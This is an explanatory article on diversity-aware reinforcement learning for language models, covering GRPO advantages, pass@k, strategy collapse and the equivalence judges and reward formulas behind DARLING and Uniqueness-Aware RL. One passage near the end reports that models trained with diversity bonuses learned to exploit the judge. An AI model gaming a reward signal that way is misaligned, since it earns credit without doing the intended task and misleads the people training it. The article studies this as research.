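# Rewarding Different Reasoning Strategies with Learned Equivalence Judges

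## Why trained models repeat one solution, and what a diversity reward tries to change

Diversity-aware reinforcement learning is a family of training methods that reward language models for good answers, and reward them more when those answers differ from one another. This matters because people often draw many answers from a model at once. A programmer may run twenty candidate solutions through a test suite and keep whichever passes, and an editor may want ten different openings for a story. The usual way of training models to reason tends to produce near-copies of a single answer, which help neither the programmer nor the editor.

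Two methods are central to this subject. DARLING (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*) uses a trained classifier to find answers that mean the same thing. Uniqueness-Aware RL (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Rewarding the Rare*) uses a larger language model to group solutions that take the same approach. Both modify group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard recipe, for reasons that follow from its arithmetic.

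### Rollouts, groups and the advantage

A language model writes by repeatedly sampling a token (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution, so the same prompt yields different text on different runs. Reinforcement learning uses this variation by having the model produce several complete answers to each training prompt. Each answer, including its reasoning, is called a rollout. A quality reward scores every rollout, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring rollouts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

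For story writing or general advice, the score usually comes from a reward model, a separate network that rates answers. Mathematics and programming can use a simpler program, the verifier. As Yue, Chen and colleagues explain in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), the verifier returns 1 if the final answer matches the known solution, or if the code passes its unit tests, and 0 otherwise. This type of training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Much of its appeal is that it needs no human raters, but the reward depends only on the result of the rollout.

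GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, determines how strongly to reinforce each rollout. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an answer ought to score. GRPO drops that network and compares rollouts with one another. It samples a group of them for the same prompt (64 in the original work, usually 8 in more recent studies), scores them, and gives rollout i an advantage:

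A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation are over the whole group. Every token in the rollout receives the same advantage. A positive advantage raises the rollout's probability and a negative one lowers it, and a larger magnitude produces a stronger effect.

If four of eight rollouts are correct, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one of the eight is correct, it gets about +2.65 and the seven failures about −0.38 each. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes this side effect of dividing by the standard deviation: advantages grow on questions where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. When all eight agree, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from the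 group.

### Equal credit, unequal growth

Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference between surface variation and strategy with three rollouts that solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0. The first applies the quadratic formula and writes out each step from x = (5 ± √(25 − 24))/2 to the roots 2 and 3. The second applies the same formula but goes straight to (5 ± 1)/2. The third rewrites the equation as (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 and reads off the roots. The first two differ only in surface variation, which covers wording, notation, layout and the amount of working shown. The third uses a different strategy, meaning a different underlying way of solving the problem.

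Now suppose that in a group of eight rollouts for this equation, three use the quadratic formula correctly, one factors correctly, and four go wrong. The four correct rollouts each have a reward of 1 and an advantage of +1, since the formula for A_i doesn't depend on the method. But three of them reinforce the quadratic formula and only one reinforces factoring, so the next group will probably use the quadratic formula even more often.

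A toy model shows this drift. It chooses the quadratic formula with probability 0.6, factoring with 0.2 and a faulty method with 0.2, using a softmax over trainable scores. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, so the average reward is 0.8. On average, a plain policy-gradient update changes each method's score in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The quadratic formula gains 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and factoring gains 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Although both methods are always right, the gap between their scores widens with every update as long as the model still gives some wrong answers. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, describe the same cycle in full-sized training, where the likelier correct rollouts are sampled and reinforced more often and so make up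 a growing share of the correct answers.

Real models do not store a separate score for each strategy, so rewarding one solution could in principle make every correct solution more likely. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, tested this by computing how much a small update on one solution would change the probability of another. On competition problems from MATH-500, solutions that used the same method reinforced each other substantially, while solutions that used different methods had a weak or negative effect on each other. Rewarding one solution that uses the quadratic formula therefore tends to make other such solutions more likely, but does little for solutions that use factoring or even makes them less likely.

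They then prove that GRPO and two of its variants end up placing almost all probability on one strategy per problem. The proof relies on assumptions about the learning rate and rollout length. It defines a strategy by how rollouts respond to updates, which only approximates what a mathematician would call a method. In their experiments, accuracy also drops abruptly late in training for both Qwen and Phi models. This last result is the least settled, because accuracy kept rising or levelled off in the training runs that Yue and colleagues and Chen and colleagues describe.

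### Counting successes over many attempts

Most of the evidence that training narrows the range of answers uses pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 comes closer to measuring whether the model can solve the problem at all, given many attempts and a way to recognise a correct answer.

Drawing k answers once and checking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, recommend drawing a larger number n, counting the c correct answers, and computing for each problem

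pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k answers that contain only failures. With n = 8, c = 2 and k = 4, there are C(6, 4) = 15 selections made up entirely of failures among C(8, 4) = 70 in total, and the estimate is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. The tempting shortcut is to take the observed success rate of 2/8 and compute 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴, which gives 0.68. Over many repetitions the shortcut comes out too low, because the curve flattens as the success rate rises and sampling noise then costs more on the way down than it gains on the way up. The first formula is correct on average.

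Pass@k counts the problems a model solves within k attempts, whatever method it uses, so losing a strategy lowers pass@k only on problems where that strategy was the one that worked. A model that solves each of two problems 20% of the time has a pass@1 of 0.2 and a pass@64 of nearly 1. A model that always solves the first problem and never the second scores 0.5 on both measures. Training that moves a model from the first pattern to the second therefore raises pass@1 and lowers pass@64.

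### The evidence for narrowing

An early sign of the problem appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote over several samples but did not improve pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k samples. Yue and colleagues then compared trained models with their untrained base models systematically in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models caught up and overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart at k = 128. The distribution of success rates suggests why. After training, more problems had a rate near 1, but more also had a rate of exactly 0. Yue and colleagues also raised the sampling temperature, which controls randomness,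 until the trained model's output was as random as the base model's. This helped slightly but did not close the gap.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) counted methods directly in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* by having a language model sort correct solutions by approach. Their measure, Cov@16, is the expected number of distinct strategies among 16 correct solutions to a problem. After 100 steps of GRPO, it fell from 2.302 to 1.786 for a model with 3 billion parameters and from 1.956 to 1.761 for one with 7 billion, while pass@1 and pass@32 both rose. So a model can get better at solving problems, even with 32 attempts, while using fewer strategies, and a study that measured only pass@32 would have missed the loss.

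Lee and colleagues' count depends on the language model that did the sorting. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, avoided that dependence by using the Countdown game, in which a player combines three or four given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. A short program can list every valid expression. During a GRPO run, pass@1 rose from 0.121 to 0.429, while the share of all valid solutions found in 320 samples fell from 0.467 to 0.268. That share fell more steeply in a PPO run, from 0.337 to 0.111, so the problem is not limited to GRPO.

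The trained models had largely stopped beginning certain solutions, but could sometimes still finish them. Given only the first number and operation of a solution family, the PPO model completed a valid solution in that family 21.2% of the time, against 1.8% without the help. These were small models playing an arithmetic game, and on longer mathematics problems Zhou and Li found that models also had trouble carrying a solution through. The result is still encouraging for a diversity reward, because a strategy that a model no longer begins but can still finish should be easier to recover than one it can no longer carry out.

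The same pattern appears in tasks without a single right answer. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on ordinary user requests, with a reward model that scored quality. On NoveltyBench, which counts how many of a model's answers to a prompt differ in meaning, the model's score fell from 5.28 to 2.08.

Researchers disagree about what the narrowing implies. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied adds no fundamentally new reasoning and can reduce the range of problems a model can solve. Chen and colleagues, in their 2026 study of overtraining, reproduced the decline but interpreted it differently. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks went from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. One success in eight rollouts suggests a success rate of around 1/8, and at that rate pass@256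 is already within two parts in a quadrillion of 1. Further training on such a problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can keep concentrating probability on the favoured rollouts. When they updated the model only on problems with no success among the eight rollouts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. A model can therefore gain new abilities while its overall pass@256 falls, so that score alone is not enough to determine whether training adds new reasoning.

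In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), however, trained versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B kept a wide lead over their base models as k grew. The comparison stopped at k = 16, though, below the range where base models often overtook trained ones in Yue and colleagues' tests. Zhou and Li also found that training on worked examples, without reinforcement learning, preserved more than twice as much solution coverage. This suggests that the way the reward works, rather than reasoning practice itself, causes the narrowing.

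### Sorting a group and rewarding the rare

If the advantage formula treats three quadratic formulas and one factoring as four equal successes, one remedy is to tell them apart before assigning credit. DARLING and Uniqueness-Aware RL both do this in three steps:

1. Sample a group of rollouts for the same prompt, as GRPO already does.
2. Sort the group into classes, each holding the rollouts that share a meaning or a strategy. An equivalence judge does the sorting, either a trained classifier or a language model with suitable instructions.
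3. Give more reward to good answers in small classes than to good answers in large ones.

In the example group, the lone factoring rollout would now earn more than any of the three that use the quadratic formula. In Uniqueness-Aware RL, this is because the method reduces the credit of rollouts in crowded classes. The quality reward still applies, and a wrong answer gains nothing by being unusual. The scheme depends on the second step, because if the judge put the two write-ups of the quadratic formula in different classes, surface variation would be rewarded as if it were a difference in strategy.

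Rewarding randomness in the choice of tokens, for instance with a bonus for less predictable text, acts on each token as the model writes it. Hu and colleagues point out that rephrasing the quadratic formula is enough to increase this randomness. A reward based on classes compares finished rollouts and counts only the differences that the judge recognises. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) also advocates shifting from local to whole-answer exploration.

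## Deciding when two answers are the same

An equivalence judge needs a rule for when two texts count as the same. Researchers first wrote such rules for short factual answers, where two sentences match if they state the same fact. That test helps little with jokes or stories, which state no single fact, or with mathematics, where every correct solution to a problem reaches the same result. DARLING and Uniqueness-Aware RL therefore use newer rules, which differ from each other in what they count as the same.

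### Answers that imply each other

Grouping sampled answers by meaning began in research on uncertainty. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) sampled several answers to a question and used how much they varied to measure how unsure a language model was. The usual measure is entropy, which is zero when a model always gives the same answer and grows as the probability spreads over more answers. It overstates uncertainty when answers differ only in wording. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 over the three strings but 0.33 over the two meanings, since the model gives Paris 90% of the time. Kuhn and colleagues called the second quantity semantic entropy.

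Computing it requires a test for shared meaning, and they chose mutual entailment, which means each answer must entail the other. One sentence entails another if a reader can infer the second from the first. "The capital of France is Paris, on the Seine" entails "The capital of France is Paris", but the reverse does not hold, so the two sentences are not equivalent. "Paris." on its own is not a statement and entails nothing, so they attached the question to every answer before comparing them.

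As the judge, Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a text classifier trained on a public dataset of sentence pairs labelled as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The classifier gave each pair of answers one of these labels in each direction, and the algorithm treated the answers as equivalent only if both labels were entailment. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand to check the classifier, which was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, two question-answering datasets.

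Later work also used large language models as the entailment judge, an approach that *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) associates with Farquhar and colleagues. The same paper compared several ways of grouping answers with a human rater's groups. A language model, a trained entailment classifier and a method based on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) all scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on measures where 1 is a perfect match. None of the three was best on every measure.

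Mutual entailment becomes too strict as answers get longer. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives the example of two accurate descriptions of what happens when ice is heated, which the entailment test puts in different classes because they order the information differently. Longer answers also contain more details, and a detail that appears in only one answer prevents the other from entailing it. Two 500-word stories would almost never entail each other, even if one were a light rewrite of the other. A judge for open-ended writing therefore has to ignore differences in wording and some differences in content.

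### Whether a second answer is worth reading

*NOVELTYBENCH* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) defines two answers as functionally equivalent unless a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories that differ only in the characters' names are equivalent under this rule, although neither entails the other. The rule suits requests with many good answers, and the benchmark consists of such requests, for example "Tell me a riddle" and "What's the best car to get in 2023?"

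Such a rule is easy for people to apply but hard to write as a formula, so the researchers trained a classifier on examples. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers from a range of language models themselves, marking each pair as equivalent or different. They used 1,000 pairs to train DeBERTa-v3-large, a later version of the model in the entailment work, and kept 100 for testing. The classifier outperformed standard measures of text similarity and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, which they had fine-tuned on the same task.

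Zhang and colleagues report the classifier's accuracy as 79% in the main text and 71.0% in the appendix, both with an F1 score of 0.811. (F1 combines the share of the classifier's matches that were right with the share of true matches it found.) On 100 pairs, 79% accuracy means 21 errors, and 45 correctly identified matches would then give an F1 of 90/111, or 0.811. An accuracy of 71% means 29 errors, and no whole number of correct matches gives that F1. The 79% is therefore probably right, and Li and colleagues report the same figure for this classifier.

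### From pairs to classes

The classifier only compares two answers at a time, so turning its verdicts into classes takes a further procedure. Zhang and colleagues go through the answers in order:

1. The first answer starts a class.
2. For each later answer, pick a random member of every existing class and ask the classifier whether the two are equivalent.
3. Put the answer in the first class that matches. If none does, it starts a new class.

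The diversity score for a prompt is the final number of classes of equivalent answers. Suppose there are four answers, where the second matches the first, the third matches neither of them, and the fourth matches the third. The answers form two classes of two, so the score is 2.

The procedure assumes that equivalence is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Kuhn and colleagues made the same assumption, which saves comparisons because one member can represent its whole class. The assumption holds for perfect synonyms, but a real judge's verdicts are not always transitive.

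Three ways of solving x² − 5x + 6 = 0 show how a judge's pairwise decisions can conflict. Solution A factors the left side into (x − 2)(x − 3) by finding two numbers that add to 5 and multiply to 6. Solution B completes the square to get (x − 5/2)² − 1/4 = 0, then factors that as a difference of two squares, which gives (x − 3)(x − 2) = 0. Solution C uses the quadratic formula, which comes from completing the square on the general quadratic equation. A judge could reasonably match A with B, because both end in a product of factors, and B with C, because both rest on completing the square, yet decide that A and C are different.

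With those verdicts, the classes depend on the order of the answers and on chance. If B comes last, A and C have already started separate classes, and B joins whichever class the procedure checks first. If the order is A, B, C, the first two form a class, and the procedure compares C with a random member of it. C joins if that member is B and starts its own class if it is A. Averaged over all six orders, the procedure finds two strategies two-thirds of the time and one strategy otherwise.

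Another rule, linking every chain of matches, would put A, B and C in one class, while a rule requiring every member of a class to match every other would make two classes. No rule is clearly right, because the pairwise verdicts do not define a set of classes. DARLING can avoid part of the problem, because its diversity bonus counts how many other rollouts the judge labels different from a given one, which needs only pairwise verdicts.

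Ordinary mistakes by the judge cause the same problem. Suppose people would call all eight answers in a group equivalent, and the judge is wrong about one pair in five, independently. The procedure puts all eight in one class only if each of the seven later answers is judged a match, which has probability 0.8⁷, or about 21%. The most likely result, at 68%, is two classes. Real mistakes are not independent, since a feature that misleads the judge once will probably mislead it again, so these numbers are only rough. Still, a judge with accuracy near 80% can create many false classes, and a training method that gives larger rewards to smaller classes will increase the reward for some answers because of the judge's errors.

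### DARLING's two classifiers

Li and colleagues could not use the NoveltyBench classifier directly because it accepts at most 512 tokens. In their open-ended training, each response could be up to 1,024 tokens long, and the judge has to process two at once. They therefore trained a new classifier on the same human labels, using ModernBERT-base, a newer model of the same general kind that accepts up to 8,192 tokens. Its input is the two responses joined by a separator. Unlike the entailment classifier, it does not receive the question.

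It agreed with the human labels on 78% of the 100 held-out pairs, compared with 79% for the original. With so few pairs, a one-point difference is not meaningful. Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and o1-mini, two OpenAI models, whether the second response would offer a reader substantially new information. Both matched the human labels less often than the small classifiers did.

That comparison favours the classifiers somewhat. They had learned from 1,000 examples labelled by the same team that labelled the test pairs, so they could pick up that team's habits, such as how big a change of plot had to be before it counted. GPT-4o and o1-mini had only a written description. The advantage still matters here, because a small trained model reproduced these people's judgements better than a large general one and costs far less to run.

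The NoveltyBench prompts exclude problems with a single right answer, so mathematics needed a separate classifier. Li and colleagues took problems from DeepscaleR, a collection of competition-style mathematics questions, and had eight models of different families, sizes and training histories write solutions. They then asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct whether pairs of solutions used different strategies, and trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, to predict its answers.

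This classifier agreed with Llama's judgement on 89% of 200 held-out pairs. If Llama consistently mistakes a change of notation for a change of method, the classifier scores higher by making the same mistake. The 89% therefore only loosely limits how often the classifier agrees with people. If Llama matched human judgement 80% of the time, for instance, the classifier could match human judgement anywhere from 69% to 91% of the time, depending on how many of its disagreements with Llama corrected a mistake.

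### Sorting a whole group at once

Hu and colleagues give their judge all the rollouts in a group together. The judge is a larger model from the same family as the one being trained: Qwen2.5-72B judges Qwen2.5-7B, OLMo-3-32B judges OLMo-3-7B, and Qwen3-32B judges Qwen3-8B. The judge's parameters stay fixed throughout.

The paper describes the procedure in two ways. In the main text, the judge receives the problem and all the reasoning traces in a single query. It identifies the main idea of each trace and groups the traces that share one, ignoring differences in variable names, algebraic arrangement and length. It then returns the groups in JSON, a format that programs can read.

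The appendix instead gives a pipeline of three queries. First, a Qwen model states the criteria it will use and explains in prose which solutions belong together. An OpenAI model, labelled "GPT/o3", then extracts the classes from that explanation. In the third query, GPT/o3 converts them into a list with one class number for each solution. In the appendix's example, solutions 1 and 5 form the first class, solutions 3 and 4 the second and solution 2 the third, so the list is [1, 3, 2, 2, 1].

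The descriptions differ in ways that affect reproduction of the method. The pipeline calls a second company's model, while the single query goes only to an open model. The main text also mentions worked examples in the prompt. The printed physics prompt has one, which separates an energy-balance solution from solutions based on Newton's second law or Lagrangian mechanics. The printed mathematics prompt has none, so it gives the judge less guidance on how broad a class should be.

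Sorting all the solutions together puts each one in exactly one group, so the output is always a set of classes. The conflict among solutions A, B and C cannot appear in the output, but the judge still has to resolve it and may do so differently from one query to the next. The criteria can also shift, because the first query has the judge write its own for each group of rollouts. It might separate algebra from geometry for one problem and two kinds of algebra for another. The medical prompt goes furthest by having the judge devise a classification system to fit the solutions it is given. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may group rollouts wrongly, particularly when lines of reasoning overlap, and that the meaning of a high-level strategy depends on the task.

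### What counts as a different strategy

The instructions to these judges set very different thresholds for calling two answers different. To label mathematics for DARLING, Li and colleagues had Llama mark two solutions as different if they used different methods, diverged at a critical step in their reasoning, or relied on different concepts, such as probability and combinatorics. The instructions also counted solutions with the same general approach as different if they "differ meaningfully in specific intermediate steps or manipulations crucial to the solution".

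Hu and colleagues' prompts exclude that case. Solutions belong in different classes only when their overall strategies are completely distinct, and "differences limited to sub-steps or implementation details do not count". In the physics version, a different choice of coordinates does not count either.

The DARLING and Uniqueness-Aware RL instructions could lead to different judgments of two solutions that complete the square for the same quadratic equation. One solution writes (x − 5/2)² = 1/4 and takes square roots. The other first multiplies the equation by 4 to avoid fractions, writes (2x − 5)² = 1 and takes square roots. The multiplication is a deliberate manipulation that shapes everything after it, so the DARLING instructions could put the solutions in different classes. The Uniqueness-Aware RL instructions clearly put them in the same class. A model that alternated between the two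 write-ups could therefore earn a diversity bonus under DARLING but no extra reward under Uniqueness-Aware RL.

Lee and colleagues offer the most explicit definition. They use the word "approach" for what is here called a strategy, and they count two correct solutions as different if they diverge meaningfully in at least one of these respects:

- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry
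- the structural definitions that set up the problem, such as introducing an auxiliary function or substituting directly
- the representational viewpoint, such as placing a figure on coordinate axes or reasoning from its shape alone

Under this definition, surface variation does not make two answers different, so the two ways of completing the square are the same. The quadratic formula and factoring are harder to classify because both are algebra, but Hu and colleagues use this pair as their example of different strategies.

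A definition alone did not produce a reliable judge. When Lee and colleagues simply asked a language model to group solutions by approach, it often separated solutions that used the same idea but differed in notation, formatting or whether they checked the answer at the end. In their final prompt, they list differences that do not justify a new class and tell the judge to merge solutions when the case is unclear. They also tell it that two solutions usually belong together if the same one-sentence explanation of why the method works fits both. Before finishing, the judge must compare every pair of classes and merge those that differ only in execution.

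A prompt that merges answers when in doubt will sometimes miss a new strategy, and training then gives that strategy no extra credit, while a prompt that splits them when in doubt leads training to reward surface variation. The second error looks more dangerous, because a model can easily produce surface variation on every problem, whereas a missed strategy still earns the usual reward.

### Checking a judge against people

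Lee and colleagues also tested how well people agree on whether two solutions use the same approach. They selected 20 problems in intermediate algebra, geometry, and counting and probability from MATH, a standard set of competition questions. For each problem, they chose four pairs of correct solutions by the same model. They considered the approach to be the same in two of the pairs and different in the other two. Seventeen graduate students with engineering-related degrees judged the 80 pairs, and two students judged each pair independently.

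The two students agreed on 80% of the pairs. Since the set was roughly balanced, they would have agreed about half the time by guessing, so 80% is about three-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Agreement varied widely by subject. It was 91% in intermediate algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability, about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The test set probably makes the task look easier than it is, because the researchers kept only problems for which they could find clear pairs of both kinds.

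The researchers settled the 16 disputed pairs themselves, then compared the labels for all 80 pairs with the verdicts of GPT-5.2, their main judge. They had developed its prompt on separate examples, so it was not tuned to the test pairs. GPT-5.2 agreed with 85% of the labels. It disagreed with only 2 of the 64 labels on which both students had agreed, so it must have disagreed with 10 of the 16 on the disputed pairs. Its errors were therefore concentrated where people also disagreed. It did no better than chance on those pairs, although 16 are too few to say more than that.

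Claude Sonnet 5, a model from Anthropic, also reached 85% but made different mistakes. It was wrong on 7 of the 64 clear pairs and only 5 of the 16 disputed ones. Despite their equal accuracy, GPT-5.2 gave the untrained 3-billion-parameter model a Cov@16 of 2.302 and Claude Sonnet 5 gave it 2.129. Coverage scores are therefore only comparable when they come from the same judge.

The table sets the reported accuracies side by side. The margins are approximate 95% ranges calculated from the number of test pairs alone.

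| Judge | Test pairs | Agreement | Source of the correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large (Zhang and colleagues) | 100, open-ended | 79% ± 8 | The researchers |
| ModernBERT-base (Li and colleagues) | 100, open-ended | 78% ± 8 | The NoveltyBench researchers |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B (Li and colleagues) | 200, mathematics | 89% ± 4 | Llama-3.3-70B |
| GPT-5.2 (Lee and colleagues) | 80, mathematics | 85% ± 8 | Graduate students, with disputes settled by the researchers |
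| Claude Sonnet 5 (Lee and colleagues) | 80, mathematics | 85% ± 8 | The same |

The highest figure does not show that its classifier is the most accurate, because that classifier is the only judge scored against another model. The 79% on open-ended answers is also hard to interpret without knowing how often two people agree about such pairs. If they agree about as often as the students did on mathematics, 79% is already close to the best achievable result.

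The evidence is mixed on whether to train a classifier or prompt a language model. Small classifiers beat GPT-4o and o1-mini on open-ended answers, but the much newer GPT-5.2, given a detailed prompt, agreed with people on mathematics about as well as people agreed with one another. The tasks, labels and model generations all differ, so neither result settles the question.

All of these tests used solutions from models that had not trained against the judge being tested. They measure how often a judge errs on ordinary text, but not how it performs once a model gets more reward by causing its errors.

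### What judging costs

Eight rollouts form 28 pairs (8 × 7 / 2), so a pairwise judge needs up to 28 calls for each group. An entailment judge needs up to 56 because it tests each pair in both directions. The class-building procedure can reduce this by comparing each new answer with only one member of each class. It needs 7 comparisons if all eight answers match, and 28 only if they all differ.

Each call takes little compute because the classifier produces only a label. Kuhn and colleagues noted that one comparison with their classifier took less time than generating a single token with the main model. But training can require many calls. Li and colleagues trained on mathematics in batches of 256 problems, which makes 7,168 pairs per batch if the judge compares them all, and each rollout could be up to 8,192 tokens long.

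A judge that sorts the whole group needs only one query, but the query is long and goes to a much larger model. If each of the eight rollouts has 4,000 tokens, that query has about 32,000 input tokens, while the 28 pairs total 224,000 because each rollout appears in seven of them. If work per token is proportional to model size, a 72-billion-parameter judge still does about two and a half times as much work on its one query as a 4-billion-parameter classifier does on all the pairs, not counting the explanation the judge has to write. Hu and colleagues allowed up to 20,480 tokens per rollout for Qwen3 and OLMo-3, so a single query could exceed 160,000 tokens. They list the added computation among the method's limitations.

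The difference widens with larger sets of answers. To measure coverage, Lee and colleagues sorted up to 64 correct solutions per problem, which form as many as 2,016 pairs. They split the solutions into batches of at most eight and had GPT-5.2 sort each batch. GPT-5.2 then sorted one representative from each resulting class, and every solution joined its representative's final class. This takes at most nine queries per problem, but it assumes that each representative accurately stands for its class. Evaluating one trained model on 150 problems cost about $7.

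That is affordable for a test that researchers run a few times, but training needs the judge at every step. Lee and colleagues considered a commercial model too expensive for computing the training reward, so they replaced GPT-5.2 with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model they could run themselves. Their comparison with human judgments had covered GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, but not the model used in training.

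## Turning classes into a reward

An equivalence judge outputs either pairwise verdicts or a list of classes, but GRPO needs one number for each rollout. DARLING, Uniqueness-Aware RL and the bonuses that Lee and colleagues tested all derive that number from the size of the rollout's class. They differ in how fast credit falls as the class grows, and in whether they adjust the reward before GRPO subtracts the group's mean or adjust the advantage afterwards. The choice between reward and advantage determines whether a method can discourage a correct answer and how strongly it penalizes an unusual mistake.

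### DARLING: the share of answers that differ

Li and colleagues define the diversity of a rollout as its average distance from the other rollouts in its group, where each distance is either 0 or 1. For a group of N rollouts, this gives

diversity_i = (other rollouts judged different from i) / (N − 1)

reward_i = quality_i × Norm(diversity_i)

Norm is a function that scales the diversity to between 0 and 1. The share of differing rollouts is already in that range, so it stays unchanged in the examples below.

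The paper mistakenly sets the distance equal to the classifier's output, which is 1 when two answers are equivalent, so a rollout would earn more by resembling the others. The distance should be 1 for different answers and 0 for equivalent ones, as the paper's illustration shows. It has four jokes about programming, two of which pun on "bug", while the other two resemble nothing else in the group. Li and colleagues give the "bug" jokes a diversity of 2/3 and the other two 3/3, but the formula as written would give 1/3 and 0 respectively.

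If the judge inconsistently matches solution A with B and B with C but not A with C, then A and C each have a diversity of 1/2. B has a diversity of 0 and earns nothing because it matches both of the others.

GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward to get the advantage. Li and colleagues omit GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, a choice examined at the end of this section. They also average the training loss over all the tokens in a batch instead of averaging within each rollout first. Averaging within rollouts divides each token's weight by the length of its rollout, so a bad 1,000-token answer is discouraged only a tenth as strongly per token as a bad 100-token answer, which favours long answers over time. The GRPO baseline in their open-ended experiments also averages over tokens, so this change does not explain any difference between their method and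 GRPO there.

### Uniqueness-Aware RL: dividing the advantage

Hu and colleagues leave the reward alone and modify the advantage. If A_i is the ordinary GRPO advantage, including the division by the standard deviation, and n_i is the number of rollouts in the same class as rollout i, then

advantage_i = A_i / n_i^α

The exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the adjustment. At α = 0 the method is ordinary GRPO, at α = 0.5 it divides by the square root of the class size, and at α = 1 by the class size itself. The judge sorts both correct and incorrect rollouts, and all of them count towards n_i.

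In the earlier group for x² − 5x + 6 = 0, GRPO gave the three quadratic-formula rollouts three units of reinforcement in total and the factoring rollout one. If no wrong rollout shares a class with these four, α = 1 gives each quadratic-formula rollout 1/3 of a unit, so each strategy gets one unit in total. With α = 0.5, the totals are about 1.73 for the quadratic formula and 1 for factoring. In general, α = 1 makes each class count once, with the average advantage of its members, regardless of its size.

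The weight 1/n^α is never more than 1, so a rollout alone in its class keeps exactly its GRPO advantage while rollouts in larger classes lose some of theirs. Correct rollouts with rare strategies therefore gain only relative to the others, although Hu and colleagues describe their advantages as amplified. Hu and colleagues also point out that this limit prevents a lone rollout from receiving an enormous weight and dominating the update.

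### Bonuses for correct answers only

Lee and colleagues sort only the correct rollouts and give each one a bonus that depends on n, the number of correct rollouts in its class. They tested three formulas:

- 1/√n
- √((1 + c)/(n + c)), a smoothed version of the first, where c is a positive constant
- 1/n

The smoothing accounts for the small number of rollouts per problem. A strategy that appears once in eight rollouts may be rare, or it may have appeared only once by chance. With c = 1, a rollout in a class of seven gets a bonus of 0.50 instead of 0.38, which reduces its disadvantage against a rollout alone in its class.

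To train with these bonuses, Lee and colleagues used DIVER, the method from *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*. DIVER gives each rollout an extra reward, alongside the right-or-wrong reward, equal to its average dissimilarity to the others in its group. The averaging is the same as in DARLING, except that the dissimilarities can take intermediate values. Lee and colleagues replaced DIVER's score with their bonuses. In their experiments, none of the three bonuses widened the range of strategies, because the model learned to exploit the judge.

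The table compares the credit that a correct answer receives under each rule in a group of eight correct rollouts.

| Rollouts in the class | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARLING's share, (8 − n)/7 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Bonus of 1/√n | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Bonus of 1/n | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Lee and colleagues call 1/n the linear variant and credit Li and colleagues with an earlier use of it, but the formula and illustration in the DARLING paper do not match that description. DARLING's credit falls in a straight line as the class grows, whereas 1/n falls steeply at first and then levels off. Under 1/n, the two "bug" jokes would each have scored 1/2 instead of 2/3.

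The two formulas differ in the total bonus they give a group of rollouts. With 1/n, the bonuses in a class of n rollouts add up to n × 1/n = 1, so the group's total equals its number of classes. Two classes give a total of 2 whether the split is four and four or seven and one. With 1/√n, the bonuses in a class add up to √n, so a four-and-four split gives 2 + 2 = 4, while a seven-and-one split gives 2.65 + 1 = 3.65. For a fixed number of classes, the square root therefore gives the largest total when the model uses its strategies equally often. Lee and colleagues preferred this because it matches their coverage measure, which rises when a model spreads its correct answers evenly.

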